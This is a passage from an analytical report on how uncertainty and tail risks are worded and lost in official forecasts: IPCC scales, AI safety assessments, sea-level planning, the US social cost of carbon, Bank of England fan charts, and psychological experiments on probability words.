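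Allan and colleagues attached high confidence to the lower limit and only medium confidence to the upper one. This warning is useful, but officials have no rule for turning it into a number. They might reasonably treat a 5% chance held with medium confidence as 5%, as 10%, or as somewhere between 2% and 15%. The same evidence can usually support either a wide range with more confidence or a narrow one with less. In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) defend a proposal to relate the confidence and likelihood scales more systematically, so that decision makers can use confidence ratings. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critique of their original paper, argues that the IPCC could not apply the scheme coherently and that the scheme might mislead readers.

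### How authors use the scales

IPCC authors disagree about how the likelihood and confidence scales relate. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, describe earlier interviews in which some authors treated the two as interchangeable, while others used confidence to judge the quality of a likelihood estimate. *Confident likely or both*, a study of three IPCC special reports, found that authors were using confidence terms far more often, although critics had already complained that the scales were hard to tell apart.

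Kause and colleagues surveyed IPCC authors in 2018. They paired "likely" and "very unlikely" with either high or medium confidence and asked the experts what range of probabilities each pair conveyed, both alone and in a sentence from an IPCC report. The experts gave wider ranges when confidence was medium and when the words appeared in a sentence, and their ranges only partly matched the official ones. It is sensible to widen a range when the evidence is weaker, but this means that "likely" has no fixed numerical meaning even among the people who write the reports, despite the rule that confidence is not a probability.

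Of the physical scientists, 81% said they followed the guidance always or very frequently, compared with about half of the life scientists, social scientists and engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered that question, and many participants skipped other questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. An AI assessment would probably also have uneven use of its guidance, since it has to draw on computer scientists, economists, biologists and security specialists, who express doubt in different ways.

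Herrando-Pérez and colleagues counted 3,191 calibrated terms in the physical-science volume of the 2013 report, 1,979 for confidence and 1,212 for likelihood. In its summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The strongest terms made up at most 8% in every part of the volume. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues call this tone remarkably conservative, given how firmly climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet. They attribute it to the guidance itself, the complexity of the research and the pressure of political argument.

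The count probably exaggerates the caution because it omits findings stated without a qualifier. The guidance allows this when the evidence is overwhelming, and the 2013 authors did it when they called the warming of the climate system "unequivocal". Caution about claims also differs from caution about danger. A scientist who says little about the upper tail until the evidence is strong avoids a false alarm, but a minister may worry more about missing a real danger. Mastrandrea and colleagues mention this trade-off but do not tell authors which error to prefer.

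Governments also affect the wording, because their delegates approve each IPCC summary line by line. The book chapter *Uncertainty* (2022) describes the 2021 approval meeting, where Saudi Arabia's delegates repeatedly questioned phrases that lacked a calibrated term. They objected to "unequivocally" and, in a statement about the causes of warming, preferred "main" to "dominant", saying that "dominant" was not IPCC language. German delegates, by contrast, asked why one well-established result was labelled "virtually certain" rather than stated as fact. Strict definitions make reports clearer, but they also give delegates a technical reason to delay sentences they dislike.

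### Low-likelihood, high-impact storylines

The likelihood scale works badly for outcomes that scientists can neither rule out nor assign a probability to. The *Uncertainty* chapter gives the example of the 2007 report, which left rapid ice-sheet loss out of its assessment and noted the omission. The 2021 report covered such cases as "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes, which could do great damage and whose probability is low or not well known. Allan and colleagues list ice-sheet collapse, abrupt changes in ocean circulation and warming well above the very likely range as outcomes that belong in any risk assessment.

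For some outcomes, the IPCC writes a storyline, a physically consistent account of how the outcome could unfold and what would follow. For an intermediate emissions path, Allan and colleagues give 2.1°C to 3.5°C as the very likely range of warming by the end of the century. A high-warming storyline assumes more than 3.5°C of warming on the same path. Researchers then use climate models that project strong warming to work out how rainfall, heat and drought would change in each region. The storyline describes what to expect if the climate turns out to be unusually sensitive, without estimating how probable that is.

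This helps a planner who wants to test a flood defence or a food reserve against a bad case. It is much less useful for deciding how much to pay for protection, since that depends on the probability. The label "low-likelihood" can also mislead, because an official will probably assume that somebody has estimated the likelihood and found it low, when in some cases nobody could estimate it.

One IPCC sentence in Kause and colleagues' survey described a collapse this century of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry heat northwards, as "very unlikely", with high confidence. In 2021, Allan and colleagues expressed medium confidence that an abrupt collapse would not happen before 2100. "Very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%. The 2021 statement sets no upper limit, so readers can see that scientists had become less sure but cannot tell how much higher they thought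 the risk was.

### The seventh assessment

The IPCC is now writing its seventh assessment and has so far kept the 2010 scales. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a February briefing for participants in two IPCC workshops, still cited the 2010 note and reproduced its chart of evidence and agreement. In October 2025, members of the IPCC's executive committee suggested discussing uncertainty language early, ideally at the first meetings of lead authors, according to minutes (IPCC, 2026). Some doubted that the three working groups, which cover physical science, impacts and ways to cut emissions, could fully agree on it. The first draft of the physical-science volume was open to expert review from 10 August to 2 October 2026 (IPCC, 2026).

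One proposed reform would suit AI rather well. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues describe a plan, by several people who had worked on the 2010 note, to replace the confidence scale with five unranked descriptions of scientific understanding: limited, emerging, medium, divergent and robust. The likelihood terms would stay the same. "Divergent" would mean that experts have evidence but draw conflicting conclusions from it. A rating of "low confidence" does not distinguish this from a shortage of evidence.

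The IPCC will give tail outcomes more space. The outline of its physical-science volume has a chapter on abrupt changes, low-likelihood high-impact events and tipping points, and a workshop on the same subjects had its recommendations ready by December 2025 (IPCC, 2026).

### Official AI assessments

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest counterpart to the IPCC's work. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than thirty governments nominate experts to advise on it. The report does not tie its words to percentages. The 2026 edition describes three plausible courses for AI up to 2030, in which progress slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates as AI speeds up its own development, but it gives no probability for any of them. Readers learn that the range is wide but not whether the fast course has a 5% or a 50% chance, and that difference matters more than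 the list of scenarios to a government choosing when to act.

The International AI Safety Report's treatment of catastrophic outcomes resembles the top row of the IPCC's table. The 2025 edition reported that some experts thought losing control of AI systems was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity. This reports the ambiguity honestly, but "implausible" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. Asking each group for a number would have preserved the disagreement and shown its size. The 2026 edition notes that several companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The IPCC used similar wording for high climate sensitivity in 2007. This wording is also vague, because a risk that nobody can exclude may be large or tiny.

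The United Nations General Assembly also created a scientific panel on AI through a resolution in August 2025. The panel's forty members are to produce an annual summary that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, which is close to the IPCC's wording. The resolution lets the panel choose its own vocabulary for uncertainty.

Government assessments of cyber threats use stricter wording for uncertainty because they borrow scales from the intelligence agencies. British analysts use the probability yardstick, and American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2015.

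| British term | Probability | American term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

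These terms do not overlap as the IPCC's do, so each one has a lower bound as well as an upper one. As a result, the same word means different things to different officials. An event with a 5% chance is "unlikely" in an IPCC report, but a British intelligence analyst would use that word only for a chance of at least 25%. The American directive also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them. IPCC authors routinely combine the two, as they did for the upper limit of climate sensitivity.

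Britain's National Cyber Security Centre applied the yardstick to AI in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025. It judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of cyber intrusion more effective, and that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" before 2027. On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of between a quarter and a third that such attacks would arrive within about twenty months. That is too high for a defender to ignore, though many readers would find the word reassuring.

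The centre's wording therefore gives more information about timing than the International AI Safety Report does. It is no better for rare disasters, because the centre uses "remote chance" for every probability below 5%. In the hypothetical forecast of deaths from AI, the ten-million-death and billion-death disasters would both get that label, although the billion-death one contributes eleven times as much to the expected loss.

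## How planners, regulators and a central bank used skewed forecasts

However carefully scientists word a forecast, officials and their advisers copy only some of its numbers into a table, then pick a few of those for a rule or a budget. Three long-running cases show how much of a lopsided distribution remains after this selection: projections of sea-level rise, the US government's price for the damage done by carbon dioxide, and the Bank of England's forecasts of inflation.

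### Sea level and the missing ice

Most of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves around its edge help hold it in place. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that warming could destroy those shelves, and called this a "threat of disaster". He saw no way to tell whether the models of the time were too optimistic or too pessimistic. Much of the upper tail of sea-level projections comes from rapid ice loss, which is also the part of the projections that scientists find hardest to assign a probability.

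Kopp and colleagues traced that tail from research papers to coastal planning rules. The IPCC's first three assessments, in 1990, 1995 and 2001, left rapid ice loss out of their tables of projected sea-level rise. The 1990 report called a rapid collapse "unlikely" within a century, the 1995 report called the likelihood "low", and the 2001 report called it "very unlikely". The 1995 report also said, in the same passage, that scientists knew too little about the conditions for a collapse to quantify the risk properly. In effect, it treated ambiguity as a small probability. A planner who used only the table would have seen neither the low likelihood nor the caveat about it.

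By 2007, observations that the ice-sheet models could not explain had made this position hard to defend. The IPCC estimated that faster ice flow could add up to 0.17 metres by the end of the century under the highest emissions, but it listed that figure separately from its totals. The table for policymakers noted the omission only in a column heading, though the text beside it said that larger rises were possible. Britain's 2009 assessment heeded the warning and added its own high-end scenario for contingency planning and for deciding what to monitor. Kopp and colleagues suspect that other users planned on the incomplete range.

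The IPCC's 2013 report gave a "likely" range for sea-level rise and warned that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add several tenths of a metre more. Its authors meant that the range had roughly a two-thirds chance of containing the true value. Kopp and colleagues checked five regional assessments that relied on these numbers and whose writers included no IPCC authors. Four took the range to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. The fifth used the IPCC's official definition of "likely", a 66–100% chance, so none used the intended meaning.

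If the probability outside the range splits evenly, a 90% range leaves a 5% chance of a rise above its top, and a two-thirds range leaves about 17%. Four of the five assessments therefore probably treated a rise with a one-in-six chance as if it had a one-in-twenty chance. The mistake was understandable, because the IPCC had taken the range from the 5th to 95th percentiles of its models and then downgraded it to "likely" by judgement, which it explained in a footnote to the summary table.

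Four of the five assessments tried to allow for extra ice loss from Antarctica, but only one cited the IPCC's caveat as the reason. The writers seem to have known about the ice loss from other sources. Five assessments are a small sample, but they suggest that a caveat beside a table has little effect on how people use the table.

### How American states cut the projections down

After 2013, several American states and cities tried to include the tail of their sea-level projections in the table itself. California's 2017 assessment listed the median, the likely range, the 95th and 99.5th percentiles, and an extreme scenario, labelled H++, with no probability attached. New York City's 2018 assessment used four percentiles and an "Antarctic Rapid Ice Melt" scenario. Both assessments took their extreme case from a federal scenario in which the sea rises 2.5 metres by 2100.

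The main table in Maryland's report instead went up to the 99th percentile of a fairly conservative set of projections, and the text below it gave higher projections from a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse. An early draft had put both sets in tables. The authors moved the higher set into the text because they feared readers would miss how much less confidence it deserved. They may have been right, but the 2013 caveat suggests that the move also made the higher projections easier to overlook.

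The state then has to turn an assessment into a rule. California's 2018 guidance boxed particular columns in the assessment's table. It recommended the 83rd percentile for decisions with low risk aversion and H++ for decisions with extremely high risk aversion. New Jersey's guidance pointed planners to a central projection and to heights with less than a 17% or 5% chance of being exceeded, depending on how much risk they could tolerate.

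These rules discard most of the distribution, but they sensibly err towards caution. The calculation that gave the best date for a licensing scheme also gives the best height for a sea wall. Planning for the 83rd percentile is right if a wall one centimetre too low does about five times as much harm as a wall one centimetre too high. So even in its least cautious category, California assumed that underestimating sea level was the worse mistake.

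### The p-box

The IPCC's 2021 report used a probability box, or p-box, to show several rival distributions at once without blending them. A p-box is a band that encloses every distribution that analysts consider reasonable.

Suppose one group of scientists puts a 17% chance on a rise of less than 0.6 metres and a 17% chance on more than 1 metre. A second group puts 17% on less than 0.7 metres and 17% on more than 1.6 metres, with a median of 1 metre. The box takes the lower of the two 17th percentiles and the higher of the two 83rd percentiles, so it runs from 0.6 to 1.6 metres. Both groups agree that the true value has at least a 66% chance of falling inside. The first group puts the chance of a rise above 1 metre at 17% and the second puts it at 50%, so the box gives that chance as 17–50%, and a wider box indicates greater ambiguity.

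The IPCC's medium-confidence box enclosed results from two large comparisons of ice-sheet models. Its low-confidence box added two more sources, a single Antarctic model that includes collapsing ice cliffs and a study that asked experts for their probabilities. For a very high emissions path, the low-confidence projections appeared in the main tables beside the medium-confidence ones, so a planner copying the numbers would have to decide whether to include them. The IPCC had enough research to produce low-confidence projections only for a low and a very high emissions path, although current policies lead somewhere between the two.

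For the year 2300, on the very high path, the ice-cliff model gives a sea-level rise of 9.5 to 16.2 metres, and the other methods give 1.7 to 6.3 metres. A single blended curve would have its middle between these ranges, at a value unlikely under either. Blending the AI forecasters' curves, as Ord suggested, would cause the same problem to a lesser degree. A p-box would keep their disagreement visible.

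Even here, the summary for policymakers showed less of the tail than the full report did. The chapter and the technical summary had the boxes, but the summary for policymakers reduced the low-confidence box to one dashed line on a chart of this century's sea level. The line, labelled "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", follows the box's 83rd percentile on the very high emissions path. A minister could easily take it for the worst case, but some of the distributions inside the box give a 17% chance of a rise above it.

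Kopp and colleagues say that whether the new format works is still an open empirical question. They would count it a success if the writers of regional assessments interpreted the likely range correctly and considered outcomes well above it. The 2022 federal scenarios, which drew on the 2021 report, are an early test. They kept a high-end scenario with strong warming and rapid ice loss, but lowered it from 2.5 metres to 2.0. This is weak evidence that the p-box works, because the 2017 edition also had a high-end scenario and did not rely on one. Many of the paper's writers also worked on the IPCC reports it discusses, so in describing the remedy they are partly describing their own work.

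### A price for the tail

American regulators had to put the risk of extreme climate damage in dollars. Executive Order 12866 requires federal agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of proposed regulations, so an agency that wants to cut emissions needs a figure for the social cost of carbon. Before 2010, agencies chose their own figures. In one rule, the Department of Transportation used $2 a tonne for damage within the United States and $33 for damage worldwide, and tested its results at $80. In a 2008 proposal, it used $7.

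The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) replaced these with four common values. Three are averages that differ only in the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future damage counts for less. The group included the fourth, the 95th percentile at the middle rate, to represent unexpectedly severe effects of warming "further out in the tails".

| Year of emission | Average, 5% rate | Average, 3% rate | Average, 2.5% rate | 95th percentile, 3% rate |
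|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $5 | $21 | $35 | $65 |
| 2030 | $10 | $33 | $50 | $100 |
| 2050 | $16 | $45 | $65 | $136 |

The values are in 2007 dollars per tonne. To calculate them, the group ran three economic models of climate change, each with five projections of population, output and emissions. Every run drew climate sensitivity from a skewed distribution with a median of 3°C and a two-thirds chance of lying between 2°C and 4.5°C. Each run produced 10,000 estimates, and the group pooled the estimates at each discount rate, weighting the models equally.

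The group urged agencies to consider the full range, but it also called $21 the "central" value. Agencies were to use $21 as the main figure and the other three values to test how sensitive the result was. The choice of value could decide whether a rule passed a cost-benefit test. A hypothetical regulation that cost $40 for each tonne of emissions it prevented in 2010 would fail at $21 and pass at $65.

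The group had added the 95th percentile largely because people may pay more to avoid a small chance of a very large loss than to avoid a likelier, smaller loss with the same expected cost. But under Circular A-4, the White House's guidance on regulatory analysis, agencies were generally supposed to assume "risk neutrality", which means judging a policy by its average result, unless they could justify doing otherwise. Without such a justification, agencies had to rely on the average and had no obvious use for the $65 figure.

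The $21 was an average, which was a much better choice than the median or the mode because an average includes the tail. But much of the tail that Weitzman and Nordhaus were arguing about was missing from the distribution behind both the $21 and the $65. One of the three models, FUND, left out catastrophic damage altogether. DICE, the model Nordhaus built, took its damage estimates from about 2.5°C of warming and extended them to much higher temperatures. The group also ruled out any climate sensitivity above 10°C. It described the dispute between the two economists and concluded that regulators needed more research before they could adopt a method for catastrophic risks.

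Pooling also hid how much the models' results differed. The 95th percentile in the PAGE model was between $82 and $142, depending on the economic projection, while in FUND it was never above $43. The pooled figure of $65 is lower than any of PAGE's five results and higher than any of FUND's. A p-box would have shown this difference, whereas a single percentile of the pooled distribution makes it look like ordinary uncertainty.

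The revised 2013 figures, given in 2011 dollars on EPA's *Climate Change* page, put the cost of a tonne emitted in 2015 at $39 on average and $116 at the 95th percentile. EPA had used the group's estimates in various rules since 2010. The tail value had stayed at about three times the average, but people outside government did not always give it the same prominence. *Understanding the Social Cost of Carbon* (Rose, 2014), a talk by an analyst at an electricity research institute, opened with a slide showing only the "central" estimate of $37, and the 95th percentile appeared only as a line on the chart that followed. One talk is little evidence of how regulators thought, but it shows how easily readers can reduce a table with one column marked "central" to a single number.

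The executive branch's own rules did not protect the estimates for long either. President Trump disbanded the working group by executive order in 2017 and withdrew its documents. President Biden re-established it in 2021, and Trump disbanded it again in January 2025. Both times, Trump's administration dropped the tail value along with the averages.

### The inflation fan

The Bank of England went further than the IPCC or the American regulators by regularly publishing a picture of almost the whole distribution. Its Monetary Policy Committee, nine people who set interest rates to keep inflation near 2%, used a fan chart. A central band marked the most likely path of inflation over the next three years, and paler bands on either side showed less likely paths. The Bank began publishing the charts in 1992, according to *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*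 (Bernanke, 2024), a review it commissioned from the former head of the US Federal Reserve.

To build the fan, the Committee first agreed on the mode, with help from the Bank's staff. It then based the fan's width on the Bank's forecast errors since 2004, giving less weight to those of 2020, and widened or narrowed it if uncertainty seemed unusually high or low. Finally, it judged how far to skew the fan towards high or low inflation.

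A common way to draw such a skew is to join halves of two different bell curves at the mode. If the mode is 2% and the standard deviation is 1 point for the lower half and 2 points for the upper half, inflation has a two-thirds chance of exceeding the mode. The median is about 2.6% and the mean about 2.8%. A newspaper that reported only the central band would tell readers that the Bank expected to hit its target exactly, although the fan chart showed that an overshoot was twice as likely as an undershoot.

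Bernanke found that the press, the public and the markets paid most attention to the modal forecast, and that the charts rarely appeared in media reports. Most of the journalists and market professionals he interviewed thought the charts had little value, even for teaching people that forecasts are uncertain. His evidence about the public is indirect because it comes from these interviews, not from a survey of the public.

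Bernanke also objected that the fan charts conveyed "a false sense of precision". He concluded from interviews and from watching the Committee at work that its adjustments to their width and skew had almost no explicit basis in data. The Committee also adjusted each chart separately, although a greater risk of high inflation ought to change the fans for unemployment and growth. A consistent set of fans would need hundreds of simulations with different combinations of shocks, which he thought impractical.

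The mean forecast depended on the same skew, so he advised the Bank to drop both the fan charts and the means. He recommended replacing them with a regular section on uncertainty that would include the record of past errors, a written description of the balance of risks, and scenarios for particular dangers.

This advice discards information that may have been better than its origins suggest. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) compared the Bank's fans with what happened and found those for inflation relatively well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fell inside the bands about as often as they should. The fans for economic growth did less well. Quantile regression, a statistical method that estimates each percentile directly from current conditions such as oil prices and spare capacity in the economy, did better than the fans in some respects,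 especially in the tails. The Committee's judgement was apparently worth publishing, and the Bank could also have used quantile regression to give the skew the basis in data that Bernanke found missing.

The inflation of 2022 would have been hard to foresee with any method. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) records that inflation peaked at 11.1%, more than 8 percentage points above the forecasts of mid-2021, and attributes about half of the error to later rises in energy prices. A fan chart whose width is based on past errors can show an error of that size only if one has happened before, or if the Monetary Policy Committee is willing to widen the fan by hand.

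### What the Bank publishes now

The Bank of England (2024) welcomed the review on the day it came out, and MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis* reported that the Bank would accept all twelve recommendations and phase in the main reforms. By January 2026 the Committee had stopped presenting its main forecast as its "best collective judgement" and instead presented it as a projection that a majority of members considered a reasonable baseline.

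In April 2026, with the Iran war making energy prices very hard to predict, the Bank of England moved away from a single forecast and published three scenarios (Reuters, 2026). In the mildest, the energy shock is short, spending is weak, and inflation peaks at a little over 3.5% at the end of 2026. The Bank's April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) presented the three scenarios as illustrations of a range of possible outcomes.

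The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November again has a central projection, in which inflation reaches about 5% by the middle of 2027, and a scenario on each side of it. In the adverse scenario, energy prices rise sharply again and stay high, and workers and companies respond by pushing up wages and prices. In the other, demand is too weak for that to happen. The report's overview gives no probability for either scenario.

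Readers of the November overview therefore learn what could push inflation up or down, which a fan chart cannot explain. But they cannot tell whether the Committee thinks the adverse scenario has a 5% or a 30% chance, or whether it is more likely than the mild one. With one scenario on each side, the risks may look balanced even if the Committee believes they are not. The Bank does show how interest rates might have to respond in each scenario, with materially tighter policy in the adverse one. The old fan chart showed that inflation might be high, but not what the Committee would do about it.

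### Who dropped the tail

| Forecast | Where the tail fell away | Who dropped it | What kept some of it in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | Early projection tables, then misread ranges | IPCC authors, then regional assessors | Extreme scenarios in state tables, and rules on when to use them |
| Social cost of carbon | Damage estimates, then the "central" label | Modellers, then the working group | A 95th-percentile column |
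| Inflation | News reports of the central path | Journalists | A skewed fan and, more recently, an adverse scenario |

In the first two cases, experts removed part of the tail before any official saw it. They had respectable reasons, mostly that they could not estimate it well enough. In the third, the forecasters published the skew and the press ignored it. Ministers' impatience with detail, the usual explanation for why forecasts end up as single numbers, does not explain any of the three cases very well.

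Legal duties did less than one might expect to protect information about skew and tails. Executive Order 12866 guaranteed that some price for carbon would appear in an agency's analysis, but Circular A-4 steered agencies towards the average. The Bank of England Act 1998 requires a quarterly report but does not explicitly require it to include a forecast, so the fan chart depended on the Committee continuing to find it useful. Charts and tables did not protect this information much better, as the Bank published its fan chart for about three decades without persuading many people to look at it.

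California's guidance included the extreme scenario in the table and specified the kind of decision officials should use it for. None of the other cases did both, though the American carbon values did include an extreme scenario. An AI forecast could copy California by giving, for example, the 10th percentile for rules that would be useless if late and the median for decisions that are easy to reverse. Coastal planners have also begun to link later decisions to particular thresholds, so they don't have to settle everything now.

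These records are not enough to establish that California's format caused better decisions. The state dropped the extreme H++ column when it replaced its guidance in 2024, but the two versions came out six years apart and drew on different projections, so comparing them would not isolate the column's effect. The documents give the height that a planner should consider, but not the height of the wall that a town later built or whether the town would have built it anyway. States that are already worried about flooding may also be the ones that ask for extreme scenarios, in which case that worry would explain both the table and the wall.

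The three cases also differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the format. Coastal planners have decades and can revise their plans, regulators must approve or reject a rule, and the Committee votes on interest rates eight times a year. Except for inflation, outcomes will not soon show who was right about the tails. Nobody will know the sea level in 2100 for more than seventy years, and nobody can ever observe the damage from one tonne of carbon dioxide. The Bank learns within three years how each inflation forecast turned out, so Aikman and colleagues could check the Committee's fan charts against events.

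## Experiments on words for probability

Officials often receive forecasts in words rather than numbers, and have to guess what probability the writer meant by "unlikely" or "very likely". Psychologists have tested how people interpret these words, mostly using sentences about climate and weather. Most participants were students or members of the public, though one study used intelligence analysts.

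### What readers make of the IPCC's terms

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, recruited 223 people from the University of Illinois community, about 60% of them students. Participants read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability each was meant to convey, along with the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside every probability term, either the IPCC's own or a narrower one inside it.

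Among people who saw no numbers in the text, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, although the IPCC uses it for probabilities under 10%. For "very likely", which means over 90%, the median was 86%, but a quarter of readers put it below 70%. The table of definitions helped only a little. Across the four main terms, 13.5% of readers' ranges fell wholly inside the IPCC's range with the table, and 6.1% did without it.

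These errors pull answers towards 50%, probably in part because of the test itself. A reader who misjudges a term that means 5% can guess up to 95 points too high but only 5 points too low, so careless answers tend to land nearer the middle. Budescu and colleagues also rewrote four sentences to get enough examples of "unlikely" and "very unlikely", which left some with double negatives. One read that it was very unlikely that heat waves would not become more frequent. Anyone who missed the "not" would have answered near the wrong end of the scale. This may partly explain why people misread "very unlikely" so much more badly than "very likely".

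Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that the team found the same drift in a nationally representative sample of Americans in 2012, and gives the public's average estimate for "very unlikely" as 41%. Readers' politics and views on climate change affected the numbers they chose.

### Numbers beside the words

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger test that Budescu's team published in 2014. It had almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Each person read eight IPCC sentences. One group saw only the words in the sentences and had the IPCC's table of definitions separately, as a reader of the reports would. The other group saw the numbers in every sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In every sample, people read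 the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

| Term | IPCC's meaning | Estimates inside the IPCC's range, words with a separate table | Estimates inside the range, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | over 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | over 90% | 19% | 37% |

Putting the numbers in the sentence roughly doubled the share of correct readings for the two extreme terms. It also helped readers tell the terms apart and made interpretations more similar across languages. In the 2012 survey, numbers helped people regardless of their ideology.

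Even so, about 60% of the estimates still fell outside the intended range. For "very unlikely", 68% did, although the sentence included the correct range. In the Illinois experiment, numbers also helped only partly. They cut the share of estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%, and the median for "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%, which is still too high. Some people may have ignored the number, and others may have given their own opinion of the claim instead of the intended meaning. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

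Precise numbers seem to work better than vague ones. In the Illinois experiment, 39% of the ranges given by readers who saw the narrower ranges fell wholly inside the IPCC's, compared with 22% for readers who saw the IPCC's wider ones. Readers' best estimates were hardly more accurate with the narrower ranges, with 55% falling inside the IPCC's range against 53% with the wider ones.

### A scale based on ordinary usage

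If readers won't learn the official meanings, an organisation could adopt the meanings that readers already have. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built a scale this way. They used the answers of roughly 340 Americans in the 2014 study, who had said what each term meant to them on its own rather than in a sentence.

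Ho and colleagues tried two methods of matching probabilities to words. The simpler one used only each person's best estimate for each word and put the boundary between two neighbouring words where the two sets of estimates crossed. The other used each person's lowest, best and highest values for a word to draw a curve of how well every probability fitted it. They then averaged the curves across people and gave each probability to the word whose average curve was highest there.

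| Term | IPCC | Simpler method | Curve method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Likely | over 66% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Very likely | over 90% | 65–100% | 75–100% |

Ho and colleagues then checked the scales against how British and Australian readers interpreted the eight IPCC sentences. The curve method's ranges contained 50% of the British estimates and 45% of the Australian ones, while the IPCC's ranges contained 27% and 25%. The result is more impressive because these readers could look up the IPCC's definitions but had never seen the new ones.

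Part of the gain comes from using wider ranges, though. A range 25 points wide for "very likely" will include more answers than one 10 points wide, however well people understand the phrase. The new scale would also let a forecaster call something "likely" at 40%, even though it will probably not happen. For rare disasters it is slightly worse than the IPCC's scale, because "very unlikely" now covers everything from 15% down to one in a million.

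In a second study, Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to rate how well each of eleven probabilities, from 0% to 100%, fitted each of eight phrases, and built a scale from the ratings. On average, this scale matched 79% of the judgements of 27 British analysts, compared with 53% for the American intelligence scale and 56% for the scale that British Defence Intelligence then used. For most phrases, the British analysts' usage was closer to the American scale than to their own country's.

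The lowest phrase, "remote chance", had the most worrying results for anyone describing a tail. The probability that best fitted it averaged 23% among the Canadians and 17% among the British, although the official scales put it at 1–5% or below 10%. The samples were small and the answers varied widely, so a few very high ratings may have raised these averages. Still, a forecaster can't rely on "remote chance" to tell even a trained reader that the probability is below 5%.

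### When the outcome is a disaster

On the IPCC's scale, a word means the same probability however serious the event is, but ordinary speakers don't use the words that way. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) surveyed 152 science undergraduates at Boston University. Half played a television weather forecaster who had to describe a 10% chance in one of the IPCC's terms. For some, the event was a hurricane that could devastate Boston, and for others it was a few early snow flurries. The other half played viewers, who heard that one of these events was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and chose the probability range they thought this meant.

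The forecasters most often picked "unlikely" for both events, but more of them chose stronger terms, from "medium likelihood" to "very likely", for the hurricane. Although the description was identical, the viewers' most common estimate was lower for the hurricane (1–10%) than for the flurries (10–33%). Patt and Schrag conclude that speakers exaggerate the chance of serious events and that listeners expect this and lower their estimates, so the two habits roughly cancel out in conversation.

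A fixed scale removes the speaker's exaggeration but not the listener's discount. Patt and Schrag illustrate this with invented losses. A hurricane with a 10% chance of causing $10 million of damage has an expected loss of $1 million, and flurries with a 10% chance of causing $10,000 of damage have one of $1,000. If people take the hurricane's chance to be 5% and the flurries' to be 15%, they expect a combined loss of $501,500 instead of $1,001,000. The error on the flurries is too small to make up for the error on the hurricane. With a fat-tailed harm, the same discount would remove even more of the total.

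This experiment was small, with about 38 students for each question, and they may have discounted the hurricane because they knew hurricanes rarely reach Boston. Patt and Schrag describe an earlier attempt to separate severity from rarity. In 1990, the psychologists Weber and Hilton asked people what a doctor meant by a phrase such as "slight chance" when it referred to warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. People gave lower probabilities for the graver conditions. When the experimenters told them that the conditions were equally common, the estimates rose with severity at first, then fell as the conditions became life-threatening.

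In 2011, Harris and Corner found that people gave the same phrase a higher probability when the outcome was severe, the opposite of Patt and Schrag's result. The size of a harm clearly affects how people understand a probability word, but the evidence does not establish whether it raises or lowers the probability they infer for a catastrophe that has never happened. Nobody knows how often AI catastrophes occur, so each listener would have to assume a rate and guess how much the speaker is exaggerating. Some experts do choose strong words to persuade, which gives listeners a reason to discount those words.

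### How "unlikely" sounds

Two phrases can suggest the same probability but leave readers with different impressions. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments, with a total of 4,150 British residents, that compared negative phrases, such as "it is unlikely", with positive ones, such as "there is a small probability". Negative phrases direct attention to the chance that the event won't happen, and positive phrases to the chance that it will.

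In the first experiment, 301 participants completed a sentence about a flood by choosing a reason why it might or might not happen, such as the area being close to a river or far from one. They also said whether a climate scientist who used the phrase in a televised discussion probably agreed with the other scientists there. Finally, they looked at a chart of projected sea-level rise and chose an amount to fit the phrase.

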